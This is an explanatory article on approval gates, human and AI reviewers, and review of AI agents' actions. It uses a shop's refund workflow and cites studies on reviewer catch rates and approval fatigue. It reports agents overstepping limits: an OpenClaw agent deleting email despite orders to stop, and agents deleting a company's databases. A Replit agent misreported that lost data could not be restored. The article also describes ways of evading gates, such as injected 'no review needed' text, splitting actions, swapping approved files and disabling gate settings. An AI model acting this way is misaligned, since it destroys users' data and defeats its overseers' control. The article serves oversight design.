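# Approval and review layers for AI agents, and who reviews the reviewers

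## What approval and review layers are

Approval and review layers are the steps in a company's software at which a person, or a second AI system, checks an AI agent's work before or after it takes effect. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending an email or issuing a refund, as well as producing text. If it misreads a question, it can pay out money as well as give a bad answer. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says that there is no agreed definition of an agent, but that most agents do some independent planning and act over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. The framework also lists human approvals among an agent's ordinary components, alongside limits on the data and tools it may use.

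### A $400 refund

A proposed action is the exact step an agent asks to take, with its target and details, before anything carries it out. Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a coffee machine arrived with a cracked tank and asks for the $400 back. The shop's support agent looks up the order, checks the returns policy and concludes that the customer qualifies. It then prepares an instruction for the payment system to refund $400 for that order to the card used to pay for it. That instruction is the proposed action, and no money has moved yet.

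Say the shop lets the agent pay refunds of up to $100 alone. Anything larger goes to an approval gate, where the software holds a proposed action until a reviewer approves or rejects it. A reviewer is a person or AI system that makes this decision or examines a completed action later. In this shop, the reviewer is a supervisor on the support team, and passing the refund to her is called an escalation. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on designing software around agents, describes how the system then pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes according to it. If the supervisor approves the refund, the payment system sends the $400. If she rejects it, the agent has to try something else, such as asking for a photograph of the tank.

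Cases can also reach her by means other than a fixed limit. *Agent-Native Applications* describes agents that request help when they are unsure what someone wants, and coordinating software that calls for a person when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting cost. Holding every refund would be simpler, but AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns that this produces rubber-stamp approvals. Reviewing every refund is also expensive. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a technology officer at the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. That figure is not a reliable basis for a shop's budget, because it is second-hand, comes from a vendor's opinion piece and covers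 only one kind of workflow.

The supervisor can only catch errors that her screen shows. If it shows only the plan "Refund the customer for the broken machine," she may approve it without knowing that the agent has wrongly entered $4,000 or picked the card of another customer with the same surname. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), which examines agents in digital and physical settings, makes the general point that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the low-level details. This is why the definition of a proposed action requires the exact step.

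Banks used this arrangement long before AI agents existed. They call it maker-checker, and it means that whoever prepares a transaction may not also approve it. Citi recommends it to business customers so that a second person can catch honest mistakes and suspicious requests. *Segregation of duties*, guidance from New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office, uses the same separation against internal fraud, so that one employee cannot make, approve and reconcile the same card payments. In the refund example, the agent is the maker and the supervisor is the checker.

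### Before, during and after

Only review before the action can stop the first bad payment, but it delays honest customers along with dishonest ones. It also works only if the agent waits for approval before doing anything irreversible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls asking afterward "notification rather than control".

The research firm Gartner recommends four checkpoints for AI agents, which ITmedia's *AIエージェントワークフローに人間のチェックをどう組み込むか* (2026) summarises in Japanese. The first is before high-impact actions, and the second is a pause mid-task when the agent meets an ambiguity. The third is a check on finished output before it reaches a customer or another system, which works only where the company can reliably hold the output back. The fourth is a review of a sample of completed cases.

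With live monitoring, the agent's actions go ahead while a person or program watches and can stop the agent. Suppose the agent misreads a change in the returns policy and starts refunding everyone who mentions a scratch. A monitor that detects fifteen such refunds in ten minutes can prevent the sixteenth, but the first fifteen have already been paid unless the payments are still in a queue.

*The Two Boundaries* (2026), a paper on the structural limits of AI governance, argues that a monitor can detect violations but cannot prevent them unless it has the authority and the mechanism to block their effects. The paper also warns that even if a monitor watches 99 per cent of the routes by which an agent can affect the outside world, the missing 1 per cent compounds over hundreds or thousands of actions. If every action had an independent 1 per cent chance of taking an unwatched route, a run of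 100 actions would include at least one unwatched action about 63 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). This calculation illustrates how a gap can grow, but it is not an estimate for any actual system, because real agents may not choose routes at random. A refund agent that uses one payment tool a thousand times, for example, may never leave the watched route.

A stop button also does little to undo what an agent has already done. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that emergency shutdowns and rollbacks may fail when agents take consequential and irreversible actions. If the agent sends someone $400 by mistake, the shop can at least ask for it back, but it cannot unsend an email that contained another customer's address.

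Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards helps recover losses and stop the next bad action, though it can't prevent the actions under review. For example, someone reads a sample of last week's refunds, finds that the agent has misunderstood the policy on scratches, and corrects its instructions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction in medicine. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report for one patient is performing real-time oversight. Systemic oversight is the work of a designer who watches performance across many patients, where a decline can show up that no single report would reveal, and eventually retrains the system.

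Bookkeepers have long had to decide how much weight to put on each. Ross Anderson, in *Banking and Bookkeeping*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, sums up internal controls as "prevent – detect – recover". Banks may discover a fraudulent bank guarantee only when a borrower defaults, by which time the money is hard to get back, so they put extra effort into prevention and may require two people to authorise the guarantee. Cashiers can easily take cash, so the bank counts it every day before they go home. By the same reasoning, the shop could leave small refunds to a later check, while a large transfer to an unfamiliar account ought to wait for approval.

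### In the loop and on the loop

Companies usually describe approval and review layers for AI agents as having a human "in the loop", where the action waits until the person decides, or "on the loop", where the action proceeds unless the person steps in. If the supervisor is away, a $400 payment waits in the first case but goes through in the second.

Much of the vocabulary comes from debates about weapons. In a 2012 report on autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch described on-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and use force under an operator who can override them. It also counted some of these weapons as fully autonomous because it judged the supervision too limited to matter. Supervision of AI agents in an office can be just as limited if nobody has time to read the dashboard that monitors them.

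"In the loop" is the vaguer phrase. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, a law article on military AI, finds that it generally conveys only some degree of direct human involvement, yet appears even in the White House's policy on nuclear weapons. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three traditions that have since merged. In aviation, the human's role was to prevent unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, to give responses that help train the system. One click on "approve" may now have to serve all three purposes.

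IMDA offers a more useful scale with four levels. At the most restrictive level, a person reviews and approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can intervene at any time. At the third, the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount. The shop's $100 limit places it at this level. At the loosest level, the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions later.

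Firms also move along this scale. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at the IT services company Cognizant, says in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that people at the company sign off on transactions that agents initiate, under criteria such as legal review. He says Cognizant is adding on-the-loop processes as its trust in the agents grows. In some of these, one agent checks another's work and decides when to bring in a person, so an AI system controls which cases the person sees.

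### Catch rate and false alarm rate

Two rates measure how good a reviewer is, which neither phrase indicates. The catch rate is the share of bad actions shown to a reviewer that the reviewer stops. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that a rule or reviewer stops. The following invented counts are for 1,000 refunds that reach the supervisor.

| | Supervisor stops it | Supervisor approves it | Total |
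|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad refunds | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Acceptable refunds | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

Her catch rate is 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent, and her false alarm rate is 49 out of 980, or 5 per cent. Even with that low false alarm rate, 49 of the 64 refunds she stopped were fine, because acceptable refunds far outnumber bad ones. Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. She decides correctly in 94.6 per cent of cases, while a supervisor who approved everything without reading it would be correct in 98 per cent but catch no bad refunds.

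The catch rate and the false alarm rate need to be reported together, since an overseer can catch every bad refund by rejecting all refunds. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until they warrant an intervention. An overseer who acts on weaker cues will stop more bad refunds and more good ones. To stop more bad refunds without stopping more good ones, she needs better information or more skill in reading it.

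The catch rate also counts only the refunds the reviewer sees. Suppose another ten bad refunds fell below the $100 limit and went out automatically. The supervisor's catch rate would still be 75 per cent, but the shop would have stopped only 15 of 30 bad refunds.

### Who reviews the reviewers

Making the table required knowing which 20 refunds were bad. In a real shop, the five bad refunds that the supervisor approved would be mixed in with 931 good ones and look much like them. To find them, someone else has to review the supervisor's decisions, and that person can make mistakes too.

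Every review layer leads to a regress, because each new reviewer must also be trusted or checked. Before the shop installed the gate, it trusted the agent to pay the right refunds, and now it trusts the supervisor to stop any wrong ones. If it appoints a manager to check the supervisor, it then has to trust the manager.

Ordinary companies have long chains of this kind. In Anderson's example of a corporate purchase, clerks match the order, the delivery and the invoice, and an accounts manager signs the cheque. The line manager's boss, the internal auditors and the external auditors provide further layers of review. Even the external auditors can be wrong. Anderson says that in 2020 the big four accountancy firms were still pressing clients to change their passwords regularly, based on advice that NIST, the American standards body, had retracted years before.

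*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) formalizes the regress. It represents each observer by the situations it can and cannot tell apart, and calls one observer sharper than another if it draws finer distinctions. Certifying that an evaluator draws fine enough distinctions would require a sharper evaluator, which would then need certifying itself. With finitely many situations the chain ends, but no observer in it can establish that the last one is good enough.

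Suppose the approval screen reads "refund to card on file" and a fraudster has changed the card on file. The supervisor can't tell this refund from an honest one, and neither can a manager or a third reviewer who sees the same screen. The shop therefore can't be certain that an approved refund is honest, but it can manage with less than certainty. It can learn a good deal about its supervisor by slipping refunds it knows are bad into her queue, a test that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends for human overseers.

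If another AI system reviews an agent's actions, that system also needs a reviewer. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls this approach promising but potentially perilous, because monitoring agents are open to the same risks as the agents they monitor. If their presence leads people to rely on agents more, a failure could do wider damage. For example, a shop that raised its refund limit to $5,000 because an AI system was reviewing refunds could lose more money if that system failed.

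A review layer raises two problems that need different remedies. One is whether the review works, which can be measured by catch rates and false alarm rates, and the other is who has the authority to answer for it when it fails. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, an opinion piece about American federal agencies, observes that a reviewer can satisfy a human-in-the-loop requirement while lacking the information, time or institutional support to challenge the system. It argues that somebody should have the power to suspend the system and should accept responsibility when things go wrong. In a company, this is the process owner, the named person with authority to change or stop a workflow and its review rules.

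A shop might employ an excellent supervisor but have nobody who answers for the refunds she misses, or it might name a responsible director while the supervisor approves everything unread. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. When they tried their framework on a hiring system, they found a risk that the division of responsibility between two formally designated overseers would be unclear. An extra reviewer may therefore catch more bad refunds but make it harder to establish who should have caught the ones that got through.

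## How an approval gate is built

Before the supervisor sees the $400 refund, the gate's software has to work out what kind of action it is and apply fixed rules that let the refund run, refuse it or hold it for her. After she decides, the software has to make sure the payment system sends exactly what she approved, and then log the result.

### Sorting actions by impact and reversibility

The first step is to sort proposed actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo it. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* uses three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically. Medium-risk actions also run automatically, but the system notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. In the shop, looking up an order belongs in the lowest tier and a $400 refund in the highest, while a $30 store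 credit could go in the middle.

Whether an action is reversible depends partly on the company's own systems. Deleting a customer record may be permanent if the company has no backups, but it is only a nuisance if the company backs up hourly. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) describes a product from the data-security company Rubrik that takes snapshots of files and databases so that a company can roll back an agent's changes. A Rubrik manager warned that bank transfers and actions outside the company are harder to undo. Someone also has to know that a change can be undone. When a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database in 2025, it wrongly reported to him that the data could not be restored.

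Whether a request needs approval should depend on more than the type of action. AWS advises companies to combine the action type with signals from the moment of the request, such as frequency, time of day and recent anomalies. For example, forty $60 refunds to the same card in an hour are unusual, even though a single one is routine.

AWS also warns against leaving this sorting to a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the request. A fraudster could write "routine adjustment, no review needed" in a complaint, and the model might classify the request as routine. Fixed rules should determine the result, though they can use a model's assessment as one input.

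Fixed rules can also miss dangerous actions. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026), written by employees of a company that sells such a gate, describes software that assigns each computer command to one of 33 classes, choosing the most severe when several fit. Taneja and Weber tested it by rewriting dangerous commands without changing their effect. The software recognised every command hidden inside another command, but none of the three that split a dangerous download into separate steps, because no single step was dangerous. A refund gate has the same weakness if an agent can split a $400 refund into four of $100, each just within the limit. The shop needs a rule that adds up the refunds on an order.

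### Allow, ask or deny

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) builds a gate that returns one of three verdicts: allow, ask or deny. The shop might allow refunds of up to $100, ask the supervisor about larger ones, and deny any refund to a card that did not pay for the order. Denying those refunds automatically means the supervisor doesn't have to review requests she should never approve.

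People who write permission rules for an agent may overuse "ask", which looks like the cautious choice. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass nobody had requested. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third wrote rules in advance, choosing allow, ask or never for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

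The people who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who decided every action individually (95 per cent confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the overreach reached them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of those prompts. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, 133 had a person's approval and 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

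Yan cannot say why these participants approved so readily. They saw only the actions their own rules had sent back to them, so their approval rate is hard to compare with the other groups' rates. Some of them also joined after random assignment had ended, though the main result held among those who joined earlier. The errands were personal and no real money was at stake, so the percentages may not apply to a company's reviewers. Still, a company that answers "ask" to every policy question postpones its decisions until a busy person has to make them one at a time. In Yan's study, every action that read private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of them without stopping anything useful, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

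A company can also turn repeated approvals into a standing rule. AWS suggests limiting each rule to a specific command, set of details or resource, and making it easy to revoke. The supervisor might let the agent replace broken filters costing up to $120 without asking her again, but if she gave standing approval for "all refunds", she would no longer review any of them.

### Holding the action

While the supervisor decides, the software has to save the pending refund, because a crash could erase it if it were held only in temporary memory. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, documentation from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a gate that records the exact function and its details and pauses before the tool runs. The record survives a restart and can wait for months.

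Approval and rejection are only two of the ways a wait can end or change.

| What happens | Effect on the $400 refund |
|---|---|
| Approve | The payment system sends the refund that the supervisor saw |
| Reject | No money moves, and the agent receives her reason |
| Edit | The changed refund becomes a new proposed action and goes through the rules again |
| Reassign | The refund keeps waiting, now for another authorised reviewer |
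| Expire | No money moves, and the log shows that nobody decided |

PromptQL's *How to Make an AI Wait for Human Approval Before Acting* (2026), a software vendor's guide, describes a process in which a reviewer can send a proposal back with a comment, which the agent uses to revise and resubmit it. That works well for a clumsy email, but with payments, a reviewer's own edit can undermine maker-checker. If the supervisor changes $400 to $500 and then approves it, she becomes the maker of a $500 refund that nobody else has checked. The shop could let her reduce an amount alone but require a second person to approve an increase.

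Silence should not count as approval, because the supervisor may be ill or have 200 other requests waiting. If unanswered refund requests went through after a day, a fraudster could apply on a Friday evening, or flood the queue until she fell behind. Jing's gate denies an unanswered request after a fixed time, and the record does not attribute the denial to any individual.

Letting a request expire can also harm people who have done nothing wrong, such as the customer with the cracked coffee machine. Cloudflare's example therefore sends a reminder after four hours, passes the request to a manager after 24 hours, and stops waiting after seven days. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the action runs unless the person cancels it. That can suit an internal calendar entry, but it is on-the-loop supervision, so the result should not be recorded as an approval.

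### What the request must show

PromptQL recommends showing the reviewer the target, its current state, the exact change and the reason, with a link to the conversation behind the proposal. AWS also recommends including the data the agent used and the possible consequences. For the coffee machine, the request might look like this.

| Part of the request | What the supervisor sees |
|---|---|
| Target | Order 5512, paid with the Visa card ending 4417 |
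| Current state | $400 paid on 3 March, no earlier refund |
| Exact change | Refund $400.00 to the Visa card ending 4417 |
| Reason | Customer reports a cracked tank, and the policy covers damage on arrival |
| Evidence | Customer's message, no photograph |
| Consequence | The shop may not get the money back |

If the agent writes the whole approval request, any error in its understanding will carry over into its summary, and the supervisor will see a clear description of the wrong refund. The software should take the amount and card from the instruction that will run, and the payment history from the order system. The agent can supply the reason, labelled as its own.

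Small display errors can defeat an approval gate. Cloudflare's sample code uses zero as a placeholder for the amount on its approval list. If a developer copied the code unchanged, the reviewer would see a $0 heading above a description containing the real sum.

Too much information also causes trouble. An agent's full record of prompts, documents and tool results can run to many pages, so AWS recommends putting the main facts first and storing the full record where the reviewer can open it. It also recommends making this material available in the same secure interface where the reviewer decides. Otherwise the supervisor may approve a refund from a one-line phone notification without opening the evidence.

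### One approval for one exact action

An approval should cover one exact action and lapse if any detail changes. Otherwise an agent could get approval for a $400 refund and then send $4,000. The usual safeguard is a digest, a short code that software computes from the instruction. Changing even one character produces a different code. The gate stores the digest when the supervisor approves, and the program that makes the payment computes it again just before paying. If the two differ, the refund goes back for review.

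The first version of Jing's gate checked a description of the approved action, but not the file that would run. In a live test, two of seven attempts to swap the file after approval deleted a decoy. After Jing added a check on the file itself, none did. In a wider set of 31 attacks on the approval process, the check raised the share blocked from 61.3 to 90.3 per cent.

An approval must also expire after one use. An earlier version of Jing's gate blocked only 77.8 per cent of the agent's attempts to reuse old approvals. Making approvals single-use raised that to 100 per cent. In the shop, an agent with a reusable approval could pay the customer $400 twice. Signed payment mandates apply the same principle to purchases.

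A digest can't detect changes outside the instruction it was computed from. If a colleague has already refunded the coffee machine by phone, the approved instruction is unchanged but now wrong. The payment program should therefore recheck the order's current state before it pays.

### Whole plans and single steps

Suppose the shop discovers a faulty batch of coffee machines and asks the agent to find the 300 buyers, email them and refund each one. The supervisor could approve the whole plan once or approve each of the 600 emails and refunds separately. With a single approval, the supervisor wouldn't see errors in individual refunds, but with 600, they would be tempted to approve without checking.

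Errors also accumulate over a long plan, and a sound plan at the start offers little protection against them. In *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), former OpenAI engineer Shyamal Anadkat says that a system with 95 per cent accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If the errors were independent, the agent would complete all 20 steps correctly only about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰).

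For the faulty batch, it is better for the supervisor to approve a plan with limits that software can check. She approves the list of 300 orders, the wording of the email and a maximum refund equal to the price paid. The agent can then issue refunds within those limits without asking her. The software holds any refund that is for an order not on the list or exceeds the purchase price. She still has to check the list, because her approval covers any errors in it. Step-by-step approval is safer when the steps can't be listed in advance or when any one of them could do serious harm.

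### User confirmation and return of control

AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* compares two ways to hand a decision to a person, with the example of an assistant that books employees' holidays. One is user confirmation, in which the employee sees the proposed dates and presses "confirm" or "reject". If she confirms, the agent books the holiday.

With return of control, the agent prepares the booking and hands it to the company's application, which shows the employee a form she can edit. She might notice that her leave starts on a Sunday and correct it. The application, rather than the agent, then makes the booking. This takes more work to build, and the application has to check the edited request. Suppose the agent has confirmed that a three-day request fits within a balance of five days, and the employee then changes three to 100. The agent's check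 no longer applies, so the application has to reject the request.

In both examples, the same person makes the request and confirms the action. She is well placed to notice a misunderstanding about her own holiday. But a customer confirming his own $400 refund doesn't protect the shop against fraud, so this kind of confirmation cannot replace the supervisor's review.

### Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach

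An instruction such as "ask me before you delete anything" is not an approval gate, because the agent has to remember and obey it. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described such a failure in February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort her email. According to her post, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting messages.

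Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time. Tom's Hardware explains that this text includes the emails as well as the conversation. When it reaches the limit, the software compresses the earlier material and may lose some of it. Yue said it lost her instruction. She sent several messages telling the agent to stop, but it carried on. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her saying that she could not stop it until she killed its processes on the computer where it was running.

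The account rests on Yue's own posts and screenshots. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* notes that the publication could not independently verify what happened to her inbox. The weakness she described is real regardless. Storing the instruction permanently would have protected it from compaction, but the agent could still have misread or ignored it. If the agent's credentials had let it read but not delete email, forgetting the instruction would have done far less damage.

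A gate has to cover every route to the action. Mondaq's *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was trying to fix a minor fault when it found an access token in an unrelated file. The token had been created to manage website domains, but the hosting provider gave every token full powers. The agent deleted the company's live database and its backups with one command and no confirmation step. An approval button in the agent's own window would not have stopped a command that went straight to the provider. For the same reason, the agent in the shop should never hold the payment system's password. It should only be able to submit a proposal, which a separate program carries out after approval.

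Jing tested how much difference this makes. In one experiment, Jing told three models (Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra) to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. The models judged each of 150 proposed computer operations five times. By Jing's scoring, they permitted 78.1 per cent of the openly dangerous operations.

That figure depends on a scoring rule. When a model answered "ask", Jing counted the operation as executed, on the assumption that an agent working alone would grant its own request. Jing did not observe models doing this. GPT-6 Astra permitted every dangerous operation under this rule, but across all operations, including harmless ones, it chose to execute 67.3 per cent of the time and to ask 32.7 per cent. A human reviewer might have refused some of those requests. The experiment is better evidence that instructions produce erratic behaviour,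 because models given the same case five times answered consistently in only 48.7 to 71.3 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

The main experiment divided the work among a planner that proposed actions, a gate that checked them, an executor that ran only what the gate had passed, and an auditor that reviewed the records. Jing tried eight versions of the system on 313 cases, which included normal work, openly dangerous operations, disguised attacks, tampering after approval and deliberate faults. With no gate, 98.3 per cent of the disguised attacks succeeded. Simple fixed rules reduced that to 43.6 per cent, and the full set of four roles to 30.8 per cent. Adding a sandbox, which restricts the files a program can change, cut it to 7.7 per cent. Much of the protection therefore came from limiting what the agent could reach, independently of the gate.

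The protection also made the final system refuse 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1 per cent. The gate had approved all six, but the sandbox blocked them because its limits were narrower. A shop would have the same problem if a supervisor approved a $400 refund but the payment account had a $300 cap.

Jing calculated the 7.7 per cent from a model of the sandbox. When Jing ran a subset of the attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that could be evaluated took effect. That rate is similar, but none of the five had been predicted to succeed. The study tested commands and files on a single Windows computer, so its percentages are weak evidence about refunds or emails. Its ranking of the safeguards is more likely to apply to them.

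An agent may be able to disable an approval gate even if the gate runs outside the model. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that an agent able to run commands on the same computer could edit the settings that switch their gate on. A gate is harder to disable if it runs on a separate server, under credentials the agent does not have.

### Logging the decision and the result

The log should show who approved what, and what happened afterward. AWS recommends recording the reviewer's identity, the operation, the decision and its reason, any escalation, and the times at which the request arrived and the reviewer answered. The two times show how long a request waited for an answer. If the supervisor approved 60 refunds at four seconds each, she probably did not read them.

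Expired requests need their own entry in the log. The sample log in Cloudflare's documentation accepts only "approved" or "rejected", so a developer who used it for expired requests would have to record a decision that nobody made. The log should also show whether the payment succeeded, because an approved refund can still fail.

Logs can lose entries without anyone noticing. When two programs wrote to Jing's log at once, 9.66 per cent of the records disappeared, and with eight programs the loss reached 31.32 per cent. Making the programs take turns stopped the loss. Taneja and Weber guard against later tampering by including in each record a digest of the one before it, so if someone alters an old record, it no longer matches the digest stored in the next one.

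### When review pays

Reviewing an action is worthwhile when the loss it prevents, on average, exceeds what the review costs. Let p be the chance that an action is bad, d the reviewer's catch rate, L the loss from a bad action that goes through, and c the cost of one review. Without review, the average loss per action is p × L. With review, it falls to p × (1 − d) × L, but the company also pays c. Review is therefore cheaper when

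p × d × L > c.

Suppose 1 per cent of $400 refunds are bad, the shop loses the full amount each time, and a review costs $1 of the supervisor's time. If she catches 80 per cent of bad refunds, review prevents an average loss of $3.20 per refund, a net gain of $2.20. If she catches only 13.6 per cent, it prevents $0.54, and the shop loses an average of $0.46 per review. The shop would break even if she caught 25 per cent. The 80 per cent is invented and the 13.6 per cent comes from research on human reviewers in other work, so neither measures how well refund supervisors perform.

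The same rule helps to decide how large a refund must be to need approval. Review is worth its cost for refunds above $125 if the reviewer's catch rate is 80 per cent, but only above about $735 if it is 13.6 per cent. The shop's $100 limit would be slightly too low for the better reviewer and far too low for the worse one. If the shop could usually recover half of a mistaken refund, L would halve and both thresholds would double.

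This calculation leaves out the good refunds that the supervisor rejects. Let f be her false alarm rate and m the cost of wrongly rejecting a good action, such as a second call from the customer or the loss of his future business. Review then pays only when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × m.

A 5 per cent false alarm rate, at $20 per wrong rejection, adds an average cost of $0.99 per refund. This cuts the better reviewer's net gain from $2.20 to $1.21, and the gain disappears if a wrong rejection costs more than about $44. A false alarm rate of that size is plausible. In Yan's study, the people who decided every action rejected 5.9 per cent of the actions their tasks required, although they were amateurs supervising a simulation.

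Averages are less helpful for rare disasters. A shop that could not survive losing its customer database should protect it even if the expected saving is tiny. Removing the agent's power to delete the database may work better than paying someone to review each deletion.

The hardest number to find is often p. A company that stops reviewing a type of action after ten approvals in a row may still have a high failure rate. Taneja and Weber point out that ten clean results cannot rule out a rate as high as 25.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If a quarter of actions were bad, a run of ten good ones would still happen about one time in 18. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 per cent would take 299 clean results in a row, assuming that each result really was clean. A supervisor who catches 13.6 per cent of bad refunds will approve most of the others, and the shop will count them as evidence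 that the agent can be trusted.

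## Why human reviewers miss bad actions

The 13.6 per cent catch rate in the refund calculation comes from a test in which people supervised an AI coding agent. Anthropic, which makes the agent, reported the figure in its announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

### The 1,053-person test

Claude Code writes software and runs commands on its user's computer, and in manual mode it asks for permission before running a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use it in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

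Of the 1,053 testers, 143 stopped the command and 910 approved it. Allowing for sampling error alone would put the true catch rate for testers like these between about 12 and 16 per cent. Early in a session, about 17 per cent of testers stopped the command, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more prompts.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so that drop comes from comparing different people at different points, not from tracking one person's attention as it fades. Anthropic does not say how it chose when each tester would see the command. If people who click quickly also get through more prompts, part of the drop may reflect which testers reached the fiftieth prompt.

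The testers may have been careless because the files weren't theirs and nobody's business depended on them. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. They were also trying to finish coding work that the prompts kept interrupting, whereas checking refunds is the supervisor's job. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was announcing that an AI classifier, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, would replace most of these prompts by default. It also doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so some of the 143 may just have rejected a lot of prompts.

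The test is good evidence that an approval prompt can fail most of the time. It doesn't establish a catch rate for refunds, emails or data transfers, so the 13.6 per cent used below for those tasks is only an illustration.

### What a 97 per cent approval rate shows

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. It says most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks such a high rate suggests that many people approve them without reading.

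A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is missing bad actions. If 1 per cent of actions are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent of all actions. A reviewer who rejects no good actions but catches only 13.6 per cent of the bad ones approves 99.86 per cent. The two rates differ by less than one percentage point, even though the second reviewer misses about six in every seven bad actions.

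The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to push back. They may reject a plan because they want the work done another way, not because it is dangerous, and objecting is easy before the work starts. Still, the contrast suggests that people read a plan more closely than one more command in a long series. This is a problem for a company because a plan may not show an error such as a wrong card number.

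Many users also choose to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. About 62 per cent had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode.

### How much safer an approved action is

Suppose the shop's agent proposes 10,000 large refunds and 1 per cent of them are bad. A supervisor who catches 13.6 per cent of the bad refunds stops about 14 of the 100 and approves the other 86, along with the 9,900 good ones. Her review lowers the chance that an approved refund is bad from 1 per cent to about 0.87 per cent (86.4 out of 9,986.4).

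In general, if p is the share of actions that are bad, d the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, the chance that an approved action is bad is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The table assumes that 1 per cent of actions are bad and that the reviewer raises no false alarms.

| Catch rate | Bad actions approved, out of 100 | Chance that an approved action is bad |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 100 | 1.00% |
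| 5% | 95 | 0.95% |
| 13.6% | 86 | 0.87% |
| 17% | 83 | 0.83% |
| 80% | 20 | 0.20% |

With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the share of approved refunds that are bad rises from 0.87 to 0.91 per cent, because the supervisor approves fewer good refunds but the same number of bad ones.

A log entry that reads "approved by a supervisor" is therefore weak evidence that a refund was valid if she catches few bad ones. The danger is that people treat it as strong evidence. If the shop relaxed its other checks because a supervisor now approves large refunds, and the share of bad proposals rose from 1 per cent to 1.16 per cent, the shop would send out as many bad refunds as it did before hiring her.

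### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many routine approval requests. The drop from 17 to 5 per cent among Anthropic's testers may be an example of it within one session.

Something similar may happen over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes from AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share and check code. Reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth. Over the same span, their comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Comments tended to fall most among the people whose approval rates rose most.

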